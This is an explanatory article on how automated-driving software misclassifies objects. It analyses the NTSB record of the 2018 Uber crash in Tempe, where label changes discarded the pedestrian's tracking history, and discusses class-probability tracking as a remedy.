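# Unstable classification and confident perception errors in automated driving crash investigations

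## How does a car's software decide what it is looking at, and how can it be wrong?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and did not slow the car.

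Self-driving cars, and cars that only help a driver steer and keep speed, use software that turns sensor data into a list of objects many times a second. Each entry gives an object's position, its speed and a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Engineers call this part of the software perception, and they call the label the object's classification. Saying that a car "believed" something about an object refers only to the object's entry in this list. The later parts of the software work only from the list, so a wrong entry can make a car brake for nothing or drive into something solid even when those parts work as designed.

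### From sensor to brake

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual software into four parts that run one after another: perception, prediction, planning and control. The NTSB described Uber's version, in most detail in its *Vehicle Automation Report* on Tempe, which makes it possible to follow one object, such as a cyclist riding in the next lane, through all four parts.

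The software starts with raw measurements from sensors, which on Uber's car were eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar. Cameras record colour and shape, so the software relies on them to read traffic lights and signs, but how far away they can pick out an object depends on its size and on visibility. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. It measures the speed of moving objects well but is poor with stationary ones, because overpasses and bridge abutments also return echoes and can produce false detections. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), on two collisions of Ford cars with stopped vehicles, describes this weakness. The long scan of Uber's radars reached 180 metres but covered only 20 degrees, while the medium scan reached 65 metres and covered 90 degrees.

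Lidar measures distance and outline in every direction by timing the return of laser light. It does not need daylight, and in Uber's car it reached beyond 100 metres. But Uber's lidar could not provide an object's speed on first detection. Radar supplied an estimate of the Tempe pedestrian's speed when it first detected her, but when lidar first detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software had no earlier lidar positions to compare and could not work out her velocity.

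Detection groups the measurements that seem to come from one object and locates that object. If several sensors detect the same cyclist, the software has to combine their data into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion. Uber's software favoured some sensors over others, and recent observations over older ones. Classification labels the detected object. Uber's software had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", which meant unknown. Tracking links the cyclist's current position to her recent ones. The stored positions, called her tracking history, show her direction and speed.

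Path prediction uses an object's label and tracking history to estimate where it will go next. Uber's software used the label to assign a goal, or assumed destination. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the tracking history to generate several possible paths. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still and did not count it as an obstacle unless it lay directly in the car's way. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, though the software could project a path from her measured speed as long as her label stayed "pedestrian". Whenever an object's label changed, the software left its earlier positions out of the next prediction.

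Motion planning compares the predicted paths with the car's own route. If the software expects the cyclist to keep to her lane, the paths do not cross and the plan does not change. She may be turning across the car's path, but the planner's input would not show it. If a predicted path does cross the car's route, the planner changes speed or steering, gently where it can, and the control system turns the new plan into commands to the throttle, steering and brakes. Uber classed any situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) as an emergency. In an emergency, its software first withheld braking for one second in case the alarm was false.

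### Where the doubt goes missing

A modern classifier produces a score for each class, and the software usually keeps only the class with the highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores for one object are 0.41 for vehicle, 0.39 for bicycle and 0.20 for unknown. The next step receives "vehicle", just as it would if the score had been 0.99. A tenth of a second later the scores are 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20. The evidence has hardly changed, but path prediction now receives "bicycle", perhaps with a different goal for the object. In a design like Uber's, path prediction also loses the object's history.

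The timeline that the NTSB published for Tempe gives one label at each moment and no scores, so it doesn't show how close the software came to choosing a different label. Research software also commonly uses labels without scores. Shah and colleagues write that most path predictors ignore uncertainty from earlier steps, and that most driving datasets contain no class probabilities that a predictor could learn to use. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) add in their survey of the field, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, that researchers usually test predictors on perfect perception data. A predictor can therefore score well without ever having been given a wrong label.

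Shah and colleagues compared two predictors built on the same core to see whether passing on the classifier's scores helps. One, HAICU, received each object's class probabilities along with its movements; the other, Trajectron++, received only the movements. On a dataset that includes class probabilities, HAICU's best three-second forecast missed the true path by 0.63 metres on average, against 0.72 for Trajectron++. They then gave each predictor's output to the same planner in simulated driving. With eight-second forecasts, the HAICU version earned an overall driving score of 0.79, against 0.55 for the Trajectron++ version. A crude baseline, which assumed that everyone would keep their present speed and heading, scored 0.72. The simulated scenes contained no class probabilities, so HAICU did not have its extra input in this test. The experiment supports the idea that planners benefit from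 realistic estimates of uncertainty, but it does not isolate what class probabilities contribute on the road.

Some doubts also deserve more attention than others. If a car would keep its distance from an object whether it was a bicycle or a motorcycle, not knowing which it is makes no difference. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) criticizes earlier work for mostly measuring how uncertain perception is and seldom examining whether resolving the uncertainty would change what the car does.

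### Labels that change and mistakes that hold

Classification instability occurs when the software repeatedly changes an object's label although the object stays the same. This can happen when a branch hides half of a traffic sign. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on sign recognition by small on-board computers, describes a partly hidden sign whose label alternates for several seconds between two similar, plausible types.

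A confident error is a wrong classification that the system keeps and acts on, or a real hazard that it consistently treats as absent. Ford told the NTSB that its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, could mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles. A car that acts on such a mistake slows sharply on an open road, which drivers call phantom braking. The opposite mistake, treating a stopped vehicle as background, is much more dangerous. Both come from the difficulty of telling a stationary car from a stationary structure.

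Keeping the class scores would help more with unstable classification than with confident errors. Scores of 0.41 and 0.39 show that the classification is uncertain, which is useful if later stages of the software use them, but a score of 0.98 for the wrong class gives no warning. For confident errors, the useful property is calibration, which means that about 98 of every 100 objects scored at 0.98 are classified correctly. Even a well-calibrated system would misclassify about two of those 100, and the scores would not show which two.

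Unstable classification shows up in the log as it happens, because the label changes from one line to the next. A person or program comparing the lines could notice this before any harm was done. In the Tempe log, the label alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other" in a little over one second, but the car's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

A log of a confident error looks like a log of ordinary driving. An overpass misclassified as a stopped car has the same kind of entry as a real stopped car, and a hazard that the software treats as absent may have no entry at all. In one of the two Ford crashes, in Philadelphia in March 2024, the forward camera system detected no threat and so requested no braking, just as it would have on an empty road. Exposing such an error takes other evidence, such as a second sensor that disagrees, a video, or the collision.

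The contrast depends on the software having labels to record. Some newer designs use a single network that goes straight from sensor data to driving commands, and Wang and colleagues warn that without explicit predictions it is hard to assess how such a system reasons. Any wavering inside it would not show up as changing labels in a log.

Developers have also been slow to measure instability when it is visible. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues that the usual accuracy scores for detectors and trackers miss whether an object's description stays steady over time, and proposes a new score to measure this. The new score covers confidence, position, size and heading, but not changes of label.

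Smoothing the label can also hide errors. The sign-recognition system in *Beyond Benchmarks* "locks" a label once it has been confident and consistent for long enough, and later uncertain readings do not change it. This stops the flicker, but if the system locks the wrong sign, the log shows a confident error that looks normal instead of an instability that anyone could see.

### Who is driving, and who investigates

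Who is responsible for catching such errors depends on the kind of system. The standard scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body, runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2, here called a driver-assistance system, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road at all times. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task, though at Levels 3 and 4 only in set conditions. The levels describe who is meant to do what, not how well they do it. For example, SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), tells users of Level 2 features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals".

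Two common safety functions fall outside the levels because they act only for a moment. Forward collision warning uses a sound and a visual signal to alert the driver to a hazard ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when the driver does not respond, or adds force when the driver brakes too weakly. Both depend on perception, and AEB usually requires more certainty before it acts. On the Ford cars, radar alone could set off a warning about a moving object, but AEB required camera and radar together.

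After a serious crash in the United States, the NTSB may investigate and publish a probable cause, its formal statement of what caused the crash and what contributed. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it assigns no legal liability and cannot order a carmaker or a regulator to do anything. The NTSB (2019) sent its Tempe recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and wrote that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days"; NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days. If the NTSB finds a reply unacceptable, it can mark the recommendation "Open—Unacceptable Response", as it did in 2023 over technology to detect drunk drivers.

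NHTSA has the binding powers. It sets vehicle standards, investigates defects and can order a recall. In May 2024 it issued a standard that requires AEB on all new light vehicles, most of them by September 2029. Since 2021 a standing order has also required companies to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before it and the crash involved, for example, a death, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian.

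Those reports are a poor guide to how often each make's cars crash. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85% of the total, and the NTSB doubts that differences between the systems explain such a large gap. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, while Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the other when NTSB investigators contacted it.

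States decide whether a company may test on their roads, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash. Courts settle liability and criminal guilt, and can compel the parties to hand over evidence. Companies have no such power, but they hold the recordings and know how to interpret them. Uber supplied the data and playback that the NTSB used to build its Tempe timeline, and an Uber manager served in the NTSB's vehicle automation group with a Volvo adviser. Ford recorded what its Level 2 system was doing, although no federal rule required it to, and the car in the Philadelphia crash saved more data than the car in the San Antonio crash.

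A crash is useful for studying perception only if a primary document, such as an investigator's report, a recall filing or a company's own technical account, records how the software interpreted the object. A news report or a bystander's video may describe a collision accurately without showing whether the software misread the object, read it correctly and planned badly, or was not engaged. The Tempe crash has the fullest record of this kind, the two Ford crashes have a thinner one, and documents of varying depth exist for some Tesla, Cruise and Waymo crashes. In April 2026 the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page listed two more inquiries, both still open, into a Waymo car that passed a school bus loading children in Austin and another that struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica.

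## What did Uber's test car believe about the pedestrian in Tempe?

The pedestrian was Elaine Herzberg, 49 (Fortune, 2018). At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, she was walking east across the northbound side of Mill Avenue, pushing a bicycle at her left side. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was heading north in the right-hand of two through lanes at close to the 45 mph speed limit. Uber's software had been driving for 19 minutes and was on the second lap of an 11-mile test route. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

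The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains most of what investigators established about the place and the software. Herzberg had set out from a landscaped median 71 feet wide. Its brick paths, which formed an X, made it look like a place to walk, although four signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north. She had to cross the space where two left-turn lanes begin to form, then the left through lane, and then the lane Uber's car was in.

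When the car's radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 10 feet from the median and 350 feet ahead of the car. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane. Based on the lane widths in the NTSB's report, the edge of that lane was about 20 feet from the median, so she had covered roughly 10 feet in 1.7 seconds. At that brisk walking pace, she would have reached the edge of the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software first placed her partly inside it. As far as these positions show, she walked across the road from left to right at a steady speed, but the software never predicted that movement.

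### Four rules for predicting a path

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes four rules in the car's software that matter for this crash. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier tracking history. It treated any object labeled "other" as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk and projected their path only from measured speed, for as long as the label stayed the same.

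Most of these assumptions are sensible individually when the label is right; most vehicles do continue along their lane, for example. The treatment of "other" is harder to defend. The NTSB explains in a footnote that if the software did not know what an object was, it also did not know where the object was likely to go. But the software represented the object to the planner as stationary, which dropped the uncertainty in the label and was false for anything walking.

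### The log

The table follows the final report's version of the log and adds the rule behind each prediction. The NTSB listed only the moments when a label or path changed, so each entry holds until the next. The first label came from radar, and all the later ones came from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Why the software predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
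| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | First detection. Radar estimated a speed, but the log shows no goal and there was no history |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still; not in the car's path | "Other" had no goal, and lidar had no earlier positions from which to work out a speed |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still; not in the car's path | The label had changed, so the software dropped the history |
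| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | The label had held, so the software combined a short history with a vehicle's goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left through lane | Each change of label dropped the history; when the label held, the lane goal came back |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; not in the car's path | The label had changed, so the software dropped the history |
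| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | The label had held, and a bicycle's goal was to follow its lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | No goal and no history. The car planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path | The history was gone, but this time the software assigned a goal at once. It now recognized an emergency |
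| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path | The label had held. An alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new label | No new path | The operator took the steering wheel |

The four rules are a good summary of the software's logic, but they are incomplete and don't reproduce every line of the log. The NTSB first wrote that an object in a travel lane that had just been reclassified as a "bicycle" was assigned the goal of following that lane, regardless of its history. That happened 1.2 seconds before impact. But at 2.6 seconds, when the software had just labelled Herzberg a "bicycle" in the left through lane, it predicted that she would stay where she was, and it did not assign the lane goal until a tenth of a second later. The NTSB's final report softened the wording to say that a relabelled bicycle "could be" assigned the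 goal, and added under the table that path prediction depended on numerous factors beyond those listed.

The first line is also incomplete, because neither NTSB document gives the radar's estimate of Herzberg's speed or explains why that estimate did not carry over when lidar detected her. The software prioritized some sensors over others, which may be part of the reason.

### Two wrong beliefs that agreed

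From 5.2 seconds until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software alternated between predicting that Herzberg was standing still to the left of the car's lane and predicting that she was travelling north in the left through lane, beside the car and in the same direction. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told the board meeting on the crash that the system "waffled" between labels (Transport Topics, 2019). That is a fair description of the labels, but both predictions left the road ahead of the car clear, so neither gave the planner a reason to slow down.

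The car slowed slightly in this period because it was preparing to turn right at Curry Road, the next intersection. It had generated that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. It covered about 270 feet between the first detection and the entry at 1.5 seconds without responding to the pedestrian.

The software treated her as stationary mostly because it lost her position history whenever it changed her label. To detect motion, it needed at least two positions that it attributed to the same object, and each change left it with one. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the log seems to run in steps of about a tenth of a second, which would give around a dozen readings, and the label changed several times among them. Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist at Bielefeld, discussed the problem in a mailing-list post, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019). He pointed out that a system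 that recomputed the path from nothing at each change could have no rule for recognizing that an object was on course to hit the car, whatever the object was. He was working from a press account, but the log supports his point for this stretch.

The software's prediction that she was moving along the next lane came from a different source, the goal it had assigned her. The clearest case involved no change of label. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a bicycle, and it kept that label for a full second. In that second Herzberg, at her earlier pace, walked between five and six feet sideways, more than a third of the width of the lane. Because the label did not change, the software still had her recent positions, yet the log shows her travelling along the left through lane until the entry at 1.5 seconds.

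The Tempe crash involved both unstable classification and a confident error. It is the standard example of classification instability, and that description fits about a second and a half in the middle of the timeline. In the last long entry before the pedestrian reached the car's lane, which lasted about a second, the system held one label and one path steadily, and the path was wrong. The label, bicycle, was reasonable, since she did have one with her. The error was in predicting that a bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. Hers pointed across it, and the car's video shows it at a right angle to the car at impact.

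The software generated several possible paths for each object, but the table gives only one. A path across the road may have been among the others, ranked too low to matter. The NTSB also did not publish how the software weighed an object's goal against its history. The published record shows that the goal outweighed the history, but not by how much.

The NTSB did not explain why lidar produced these labels. The cameras seem to have contributed little for most of that time. In the recordings from the car's forward camera and a separate dash camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, her shoes first and then the wheel rims of the bicycle. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much better lit than it looks in the dash-camera video, so the recordings are not a reliable guide to what a human eye would have seen. Even after she became visible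 in the recordings, the label changed from "bicycle" to "other" and back.

### The plan to steer round her

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed Herzberg partly inside the car's lane for the first time. It had just changed her label to "other", which meant it had no history or goal from which to predict movement. It therefore treated her as a stationary object sticking out into the lane from the left, and planned to steer right around her, as a driver would move over to pass a badly parked car.

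This plan was reasonable for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking from left to right, so it would have taken the car towards where she was heading. By the software's criteria, the plan remained valid for two more readings, during which she moved less than two feet. By 1.2 seconds before impact there was no longer room to pass, and the software recognized an emergency. The NTSB's table lists the plan but no resulting steering movement.

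The entry at 1.2 seconds gave the pedestrian's correct position but the wrong path, though it is sometimes taken as the moment when the software got it right. The label had gone back to "bicycle", and because she was now in the car's lane, the software assigned her that lane as her goal and predicted a bicycle travelling up the road in front of the car. This registered as an emergency only because she was already in the way. The software never identified that someone was crossing the road, and detected an object in the car's path only once it was there.

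By then the car was a little over 70 feet from the pedestrian. The software withheld braking for one second, as designed, and the operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel too late to prevent the crash.

### Could the car "see" jaywalkers?

A common short account of the crash is that the car could not see jaywalkers, people who cross a road outside a crosswalk. It is based on the NTSB's finding, quoted in Fortune (2019), that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*, published in the same month, went further and reported that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk.

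Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash and lidar detected her 5.2 seconds before it. The system then tracked her until impact, so the account that the car didn't see her is wrong if "see" means detect.

Uber's software could apparently label a person away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. The NTSB wrote in its analysis that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The software also had a rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians away from crosswalks while their label held, which would be pointless if nobody there could get the label. Ladkin, reading the early press coverage, found it hard to believe that a self-driving system would have no category for a pedestrian outside a crossing, and he seems to have been right to doubt it.

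Elsewhere in the same report, the NTSB attributes both the missing label and the wrong path to Herzberg crossing "at a location without a crosswalk" and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. This explains the path, but it is much less clear how it explains the label. The software chose a label first and derived the goal from it, so the missing goal should not have been able to change the label.

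The sentence could be literally true if the classifier used the map and was less ready to call something a pedestrian where the map had no crosswalk. The car did carry a detailed map that included road markings, but the NTSB described classification as combining lidar, radar and camera data and did not mention the map there. Alternatively, the sentence may run two failures together, a reading the analysis chapter supports. In that chapter the NTSB gives three separate reasons for the wrong path prediction: the software did not identify her as a pedestrian, it discarded her history when the label changed, and it had no jaywalking goal. The NTSB attributes the mislabelling to the difficulty of identifying objects, which it calls a challenge for any automated driving system. The second reading seems more likely, though the NTSB never says outright that the missing crosswalk had no effect on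 the label.

Uber's driving logs probably held better evidence of whether the software could label a person as a pedestrian in the middle of a block. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its other Volvos of the same model ran the same software. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, although the analysis chapter of the NTSB's report uses the word "occasionally". The NTSB's reports do not describe the logs of those encounters. When Uber replayed the crash data through later software, the software labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, even though the road had no crosswalk there. But Uber had changed other things by then too, so we can't tell from the replay why the earlier version failed.

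It would be more accurate to say that the software did not assign anyone the goal of crossing there, whether on foot or on a bicycle. In its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the NTSB wrote that the system failed to predict her goal "as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist", and under the system's rules a cyclist riding across Mill Avenue at that spot would also have been given the goal of following the lane. The system could still predict a path across the road from measured speed alone for a person whose label stayed "pedestrian", but it never gave Herzberg that label, so it never predicted her path this way.

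### What the first official account left out

The first explanation to reach the public came from the press. On 8 May 2018, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash* (Meyer, 2018) relayed a report that Uber blamed the software that decides whether to avoid an object in the car's path. The log shows that the problem began before that decision, because for most of the time the software did not identify any object as being in the car's path.

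The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* followed on 24 May, with a warning that later work might correct it. Later work did correct it, and the board adopted the final report at a meeting in November 2019.

| | Preliminary report, May 2018 | Final report, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph | 5.6 seconds, at 44.3 mph |
| Order of labels | Unknown object, vehicle, bicycle | Vehicle, then repeated changes among other, vehicle and bicycle |
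| Software recognizes an emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Braking that counts as an emergency | Harder than 6.5 metres per second squared | Harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking |
| Emergency braking while the software drives | Not enabled | Withheld for one second, then allowed only if it could prevent the collision |
| Alert to the operator | None, by design | A sound 0.2 seconds before impact |
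| Lighting where she crossed | Street lights did not light it directly | Street lights lit her path well enough for the operator to see her |

Several of these differences are refinements. The timings differ by a few tenths of a second, which does not change the sequence. The order of labels is more confusing, and both versions still appear. Lidar's labels alone run from unknown to vehicle to bicycle, so the preliminary account may have left out radar's first "vehicle". The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* does not fully resolve this, because its table gives "vehicle" as the first label and the text below gives "other". In the final report, the table and text both give "vehicle".

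After the preliminary report, investigators found that five of the six street lights near the site were working, one of them 47 feet from the point of impact. They also found that the software could brake hard in an emergency under certain conditions, which this emergency did not meet. A reader of the preliminary report alone could conclude that Herzberg was crossing in the dark in front of a car whose emergency brakes were simply off.

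The largest difference is that the NTSB's May 2018 account did not mention tracking history. It said that the labels came "with varying expectations of future travel path". The public could therefore learn that the software had changed its classification of Herzberg, which sounds like an ordinary failure of recognition. Each change was so harmful because the software then discarded its record of her movement. This rule appeared in documents that the NTSB released in November 2019, more than 17 months later.

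## Would keeping the tracking history have prevented the crash?

After the crash, Uber rewrote the rule that had discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time her label changed. The new rule would have given the software a much better estimate of how fast she was walking. That probably would not have prevented the crash on its own, because the log contains two one-second stretches in which her label stayed the same and the software still predicted the wrong path.

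### What a second of positions is worth

Uber's software had to calculate speed from successive lidar positions. Every measured position is slightly off, and over a very short time the errors are larger than the movement. The NTSB did not publish the accuracy of Uber's tracker, so the figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose each position is typically off by 0.2 metres, the errors are independent, and a new position arrives every 0.1 seconds.

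When speed is estimated from two positions, their errors combine to √2 × 0.2, or 0.28 metres. Dividing by 0.1 seconds gives a typical speed error of 2.8 metres per second, which is larger than Herzberg's walking speed of about 1.8 metres per second. Roughly one estimate in four would show her walking back towards the median.

With more positions, the software can fit a straight line through them and take the slope as the speed. The typical error in the speed is then 0.2/√S, where S is the sum of the squared time gaps between each position and the middle of the period. Eleven positions over one second give S = 1.1 and an error of 0.19 metres per second.

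| Positions | Period (seconds) | Typical speed error (metres per second) | Error in predicted position 2.5 seconds later (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 2.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Uber's car was in a lane 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide. An estimate from two of Herzberg's positions could not have shown whether she would be in that lane, beyond it or back on the median, but an estimate from eleven would have placed her to within half a metre.

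Each time the label changed, the software was left with a single position, and a tenth of a second later it was in the situation shown in the top row of the table. If it had kept every position since lidar first detected her, it would have had 27 by 2.6 seconds before impact.

Working trackers use more sophisticated methods than fitting a line. *SDVTracker*, a paper on tracking for self-driving cars, describes the common method, a filter that corrects its prediction with each new measurement and weights the two by their certainty. A filter can avoid wild early estimates by starting from an assumed speed, but its early speed estimates then come from that assumption.

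Keeping a long history also has drawbacks. If Herzberg had stopped walking, a line fitted to her positions over the last second would still have shown her moving at about 1.4 metres per second 0.3 seconds later. A tracker can also slip from one object to another, such as from a parked car to a person stepping out beside it. The car's past positions are then no help in predicting the person's path, and a change of label may be the only sign of the switch. The NTSB does not say why Uber's software discarded the history, but this would be a sensible reason to do so.

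### The goal came from the label

The software had a tracking history at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, when the current label had lasted 0.3 and 0.1 seconds respectively. Both times, it still predicted a path along the left through lane.

There is a good defence of the prediction at 2.5 seconds, which is that the discarded histories were too short to be useful. In the example, four positions give an error of 0.89 metres per second and two give 2.8, so a designer would be right to trust the goal over such noisy estimates. This defence is much weaker for the second that followed, because the label did not change and the software could have collected about ten more positions, but the predicted path stayed the same.

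The other long stretch came earlier, from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact. The label was "other" throughout, so no label change cleared the history, and by the end the software could have had eleven positions of someone walking steadily across the road. Because of the label, it still predicted that she would stand still.

These two stretches make up two of the 3.7 seconds between the first lidar detection and the moment when the software placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane. The resets can directly explain the wrong predictions only in the remaining 1.7 seconds. Keeping the history might still have helped later on. At 2.6 seconds before impact, for example, the software would have had 27 positions for the "bicycle" instead of one. But in the example, a one-second history gives her speed to within about a tenth of its value, and the software had about one second of history when it was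 still predicting a path up the lane. Lost history alone could explain the failure only if the software would have let a longer history outweigh the goal when a one-second history did not. Nothing the NTSB published supports this or rules it out.

The NTSB does not rank its three reasons for the wrong path, but by the rules it describes they do not carry equal weight:

- If Uber had only kept the history, "other" would still have meant standing still, and "vehicle" and "bicycle" would still have carried the goal of following the lane.
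- If Uber had only added a jaywalking goal for pedestrians, the log would not have changed, because the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.
- If the software had labelled her a pedestrian early and kept that label, nothing would have triggered a reset, and the existing rules allowed it to project a crossing path from her measured speed.

The label is therefore the only one of the three whose correction might have been enough by itself.

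### Uber's change and its re-simulation

By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software predicted an object's path from its goal and all its previous positions, even if its classification had changed. The software could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. Uber had planned some technical changes before the crash, but the NTSB does not say whether they included these two.

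When NTSB investigators asked what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, Uber re-simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version would have correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted that she was crossing into the car's path and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. According to the final report, that would have prevented the crash.

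This result cannot show how much keeping the history contributed, because the September version included the new path prediction, new handling of emergencies (Uber had removed the one-second braking delay) and what the NTSB called "other changes". One of those other changes must have mattered a great deal, since the software assigns a label before it predicts a path, so neither change to path prediction explains the correct label at 4.5 seconds. According to the final report, Uber also changed how the software fused sensor data, which could explain it.

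Once the label was right, keeping the tracking history may have made little difference. Up to half a second passed between the correct label and the start of braking, in which the software could have collected six positions. In the example, six positions give a speed error of about 0.5 metres per second, well below her walking speed, so even the old rule might have been enough by then. Removing the braking delay probably made no difference either, since a car travelling at 44 mph and four seconds from impact can stop with steady braking of about 2.5 metres per second squared, far gentler than emergency braking.

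To isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history, Uber would have had to run the crash data through the March software with only that rule changed, then again with each of the other changes made separately. Neither NTSB document mentions such a test.

Uber, whose car was in the crash, ran the simulation itself, and the NTSB reports the results as Uber's own account. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the input as "the sensor data from the crash", while its final report describes it as the circumstances of the crash, including "known pedestrian positions". If Uber gave the software the pedestrian's positions, the test of detection was easier than the real drive. In its own analysis, the NTSB says only that some of the post-crash changes could have directly affected the outcome.

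The engineers who wrote the September version also had six months to study this crash, and a single replay does not show how often the same software would brake for someone who walks up to a road and waits. If Uber did replay the original sensor data, the result still supports the narrower conclusion that the data contained enough information to identify Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and that the March software failed to use it.

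### Keeping a probability for every class

A car can keep an object's history without settling on one label. An object's class stays the same as the car approaches, although the evidence for it changes. *Multi-target Joint Tracking and Classification Using the Trajectory PHD Filter* (2021) describes a tracker built on that assumption. The tracker keeps several possible classes for each object and updates their probabilities with each measurement by Bayes' rule. A change in the most likely class does not create a new object.

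*Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), a paper on identifying animals, gives a simple version of the calculation. The software multiplies each class's previous probability by its new score and rescales the products to add up to 1. In an invented example, the scores for vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 in one reading and 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40 in the next, so the top label changes from vehicle to bicycle. The products are 0.0675, 0.0675 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.23, 0.23 and 0.54. Pedestrian, which came second both times, is now the most likely class.

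Multiplying the scores for each label over time could have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian if "pedestrian" was regularly a close second. If the pedestrian scores were low throughout, the result would have been "vehicle" or "bicycle" instead. The software would have stopped changing labels, but it would have held a wrong one with growing confidence and assigned her the goal of following the lane. Without the scores, it is impossible to tell which of these would have happened.

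The method also assumes that each reading is independent evidence, which is doubtful for readings a tenth of a second apart. If the same shadow causes a score of 0.6 for the wrong class and 0.4 for the right one ten times in a row, the calculation ends at 98% for the wrong class. A fuller approach jointly estimates each object's class, its motion and which measurements belong to it, since vehicles and pedestrians move differently. *All Weather Perception* (2016) states that the computation needed for an exact solution would grow exponentially over time. Three measurements can be matched to three people close together in six ways. After ten readings, that gives about 60 million possible histories, so real systems have to approximate.

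The scores may be poor. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined 1,118 hours of driving data released by Lyft. The most likely class changed during observation for 2.1% of objects. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a known class, like those in the middle of the Tempe log. A majority vote over five readings, or half a second, corrected only 1 to 3% of them, because the wrong labels usually lasted longer. The classifier was also overconfident, giving its top class a probability of more than 90% on average. Multiplying scores like these would mostly reproduce the top label.

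The same researchers released a dataset from Tokyo with unfiltered scores from a different system. On labelled data from the same region, that system's top class was correct 96.8% of the time. The correct class was among the top two 97.7% of the time and among the top three 99.2%. Software that kept the top two classes would therefore have retained the correct one in a little over a quarter of the cases where the top class was wrong, and software that kept the top three would have done so in three-quarters.

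### Weighting the predictions

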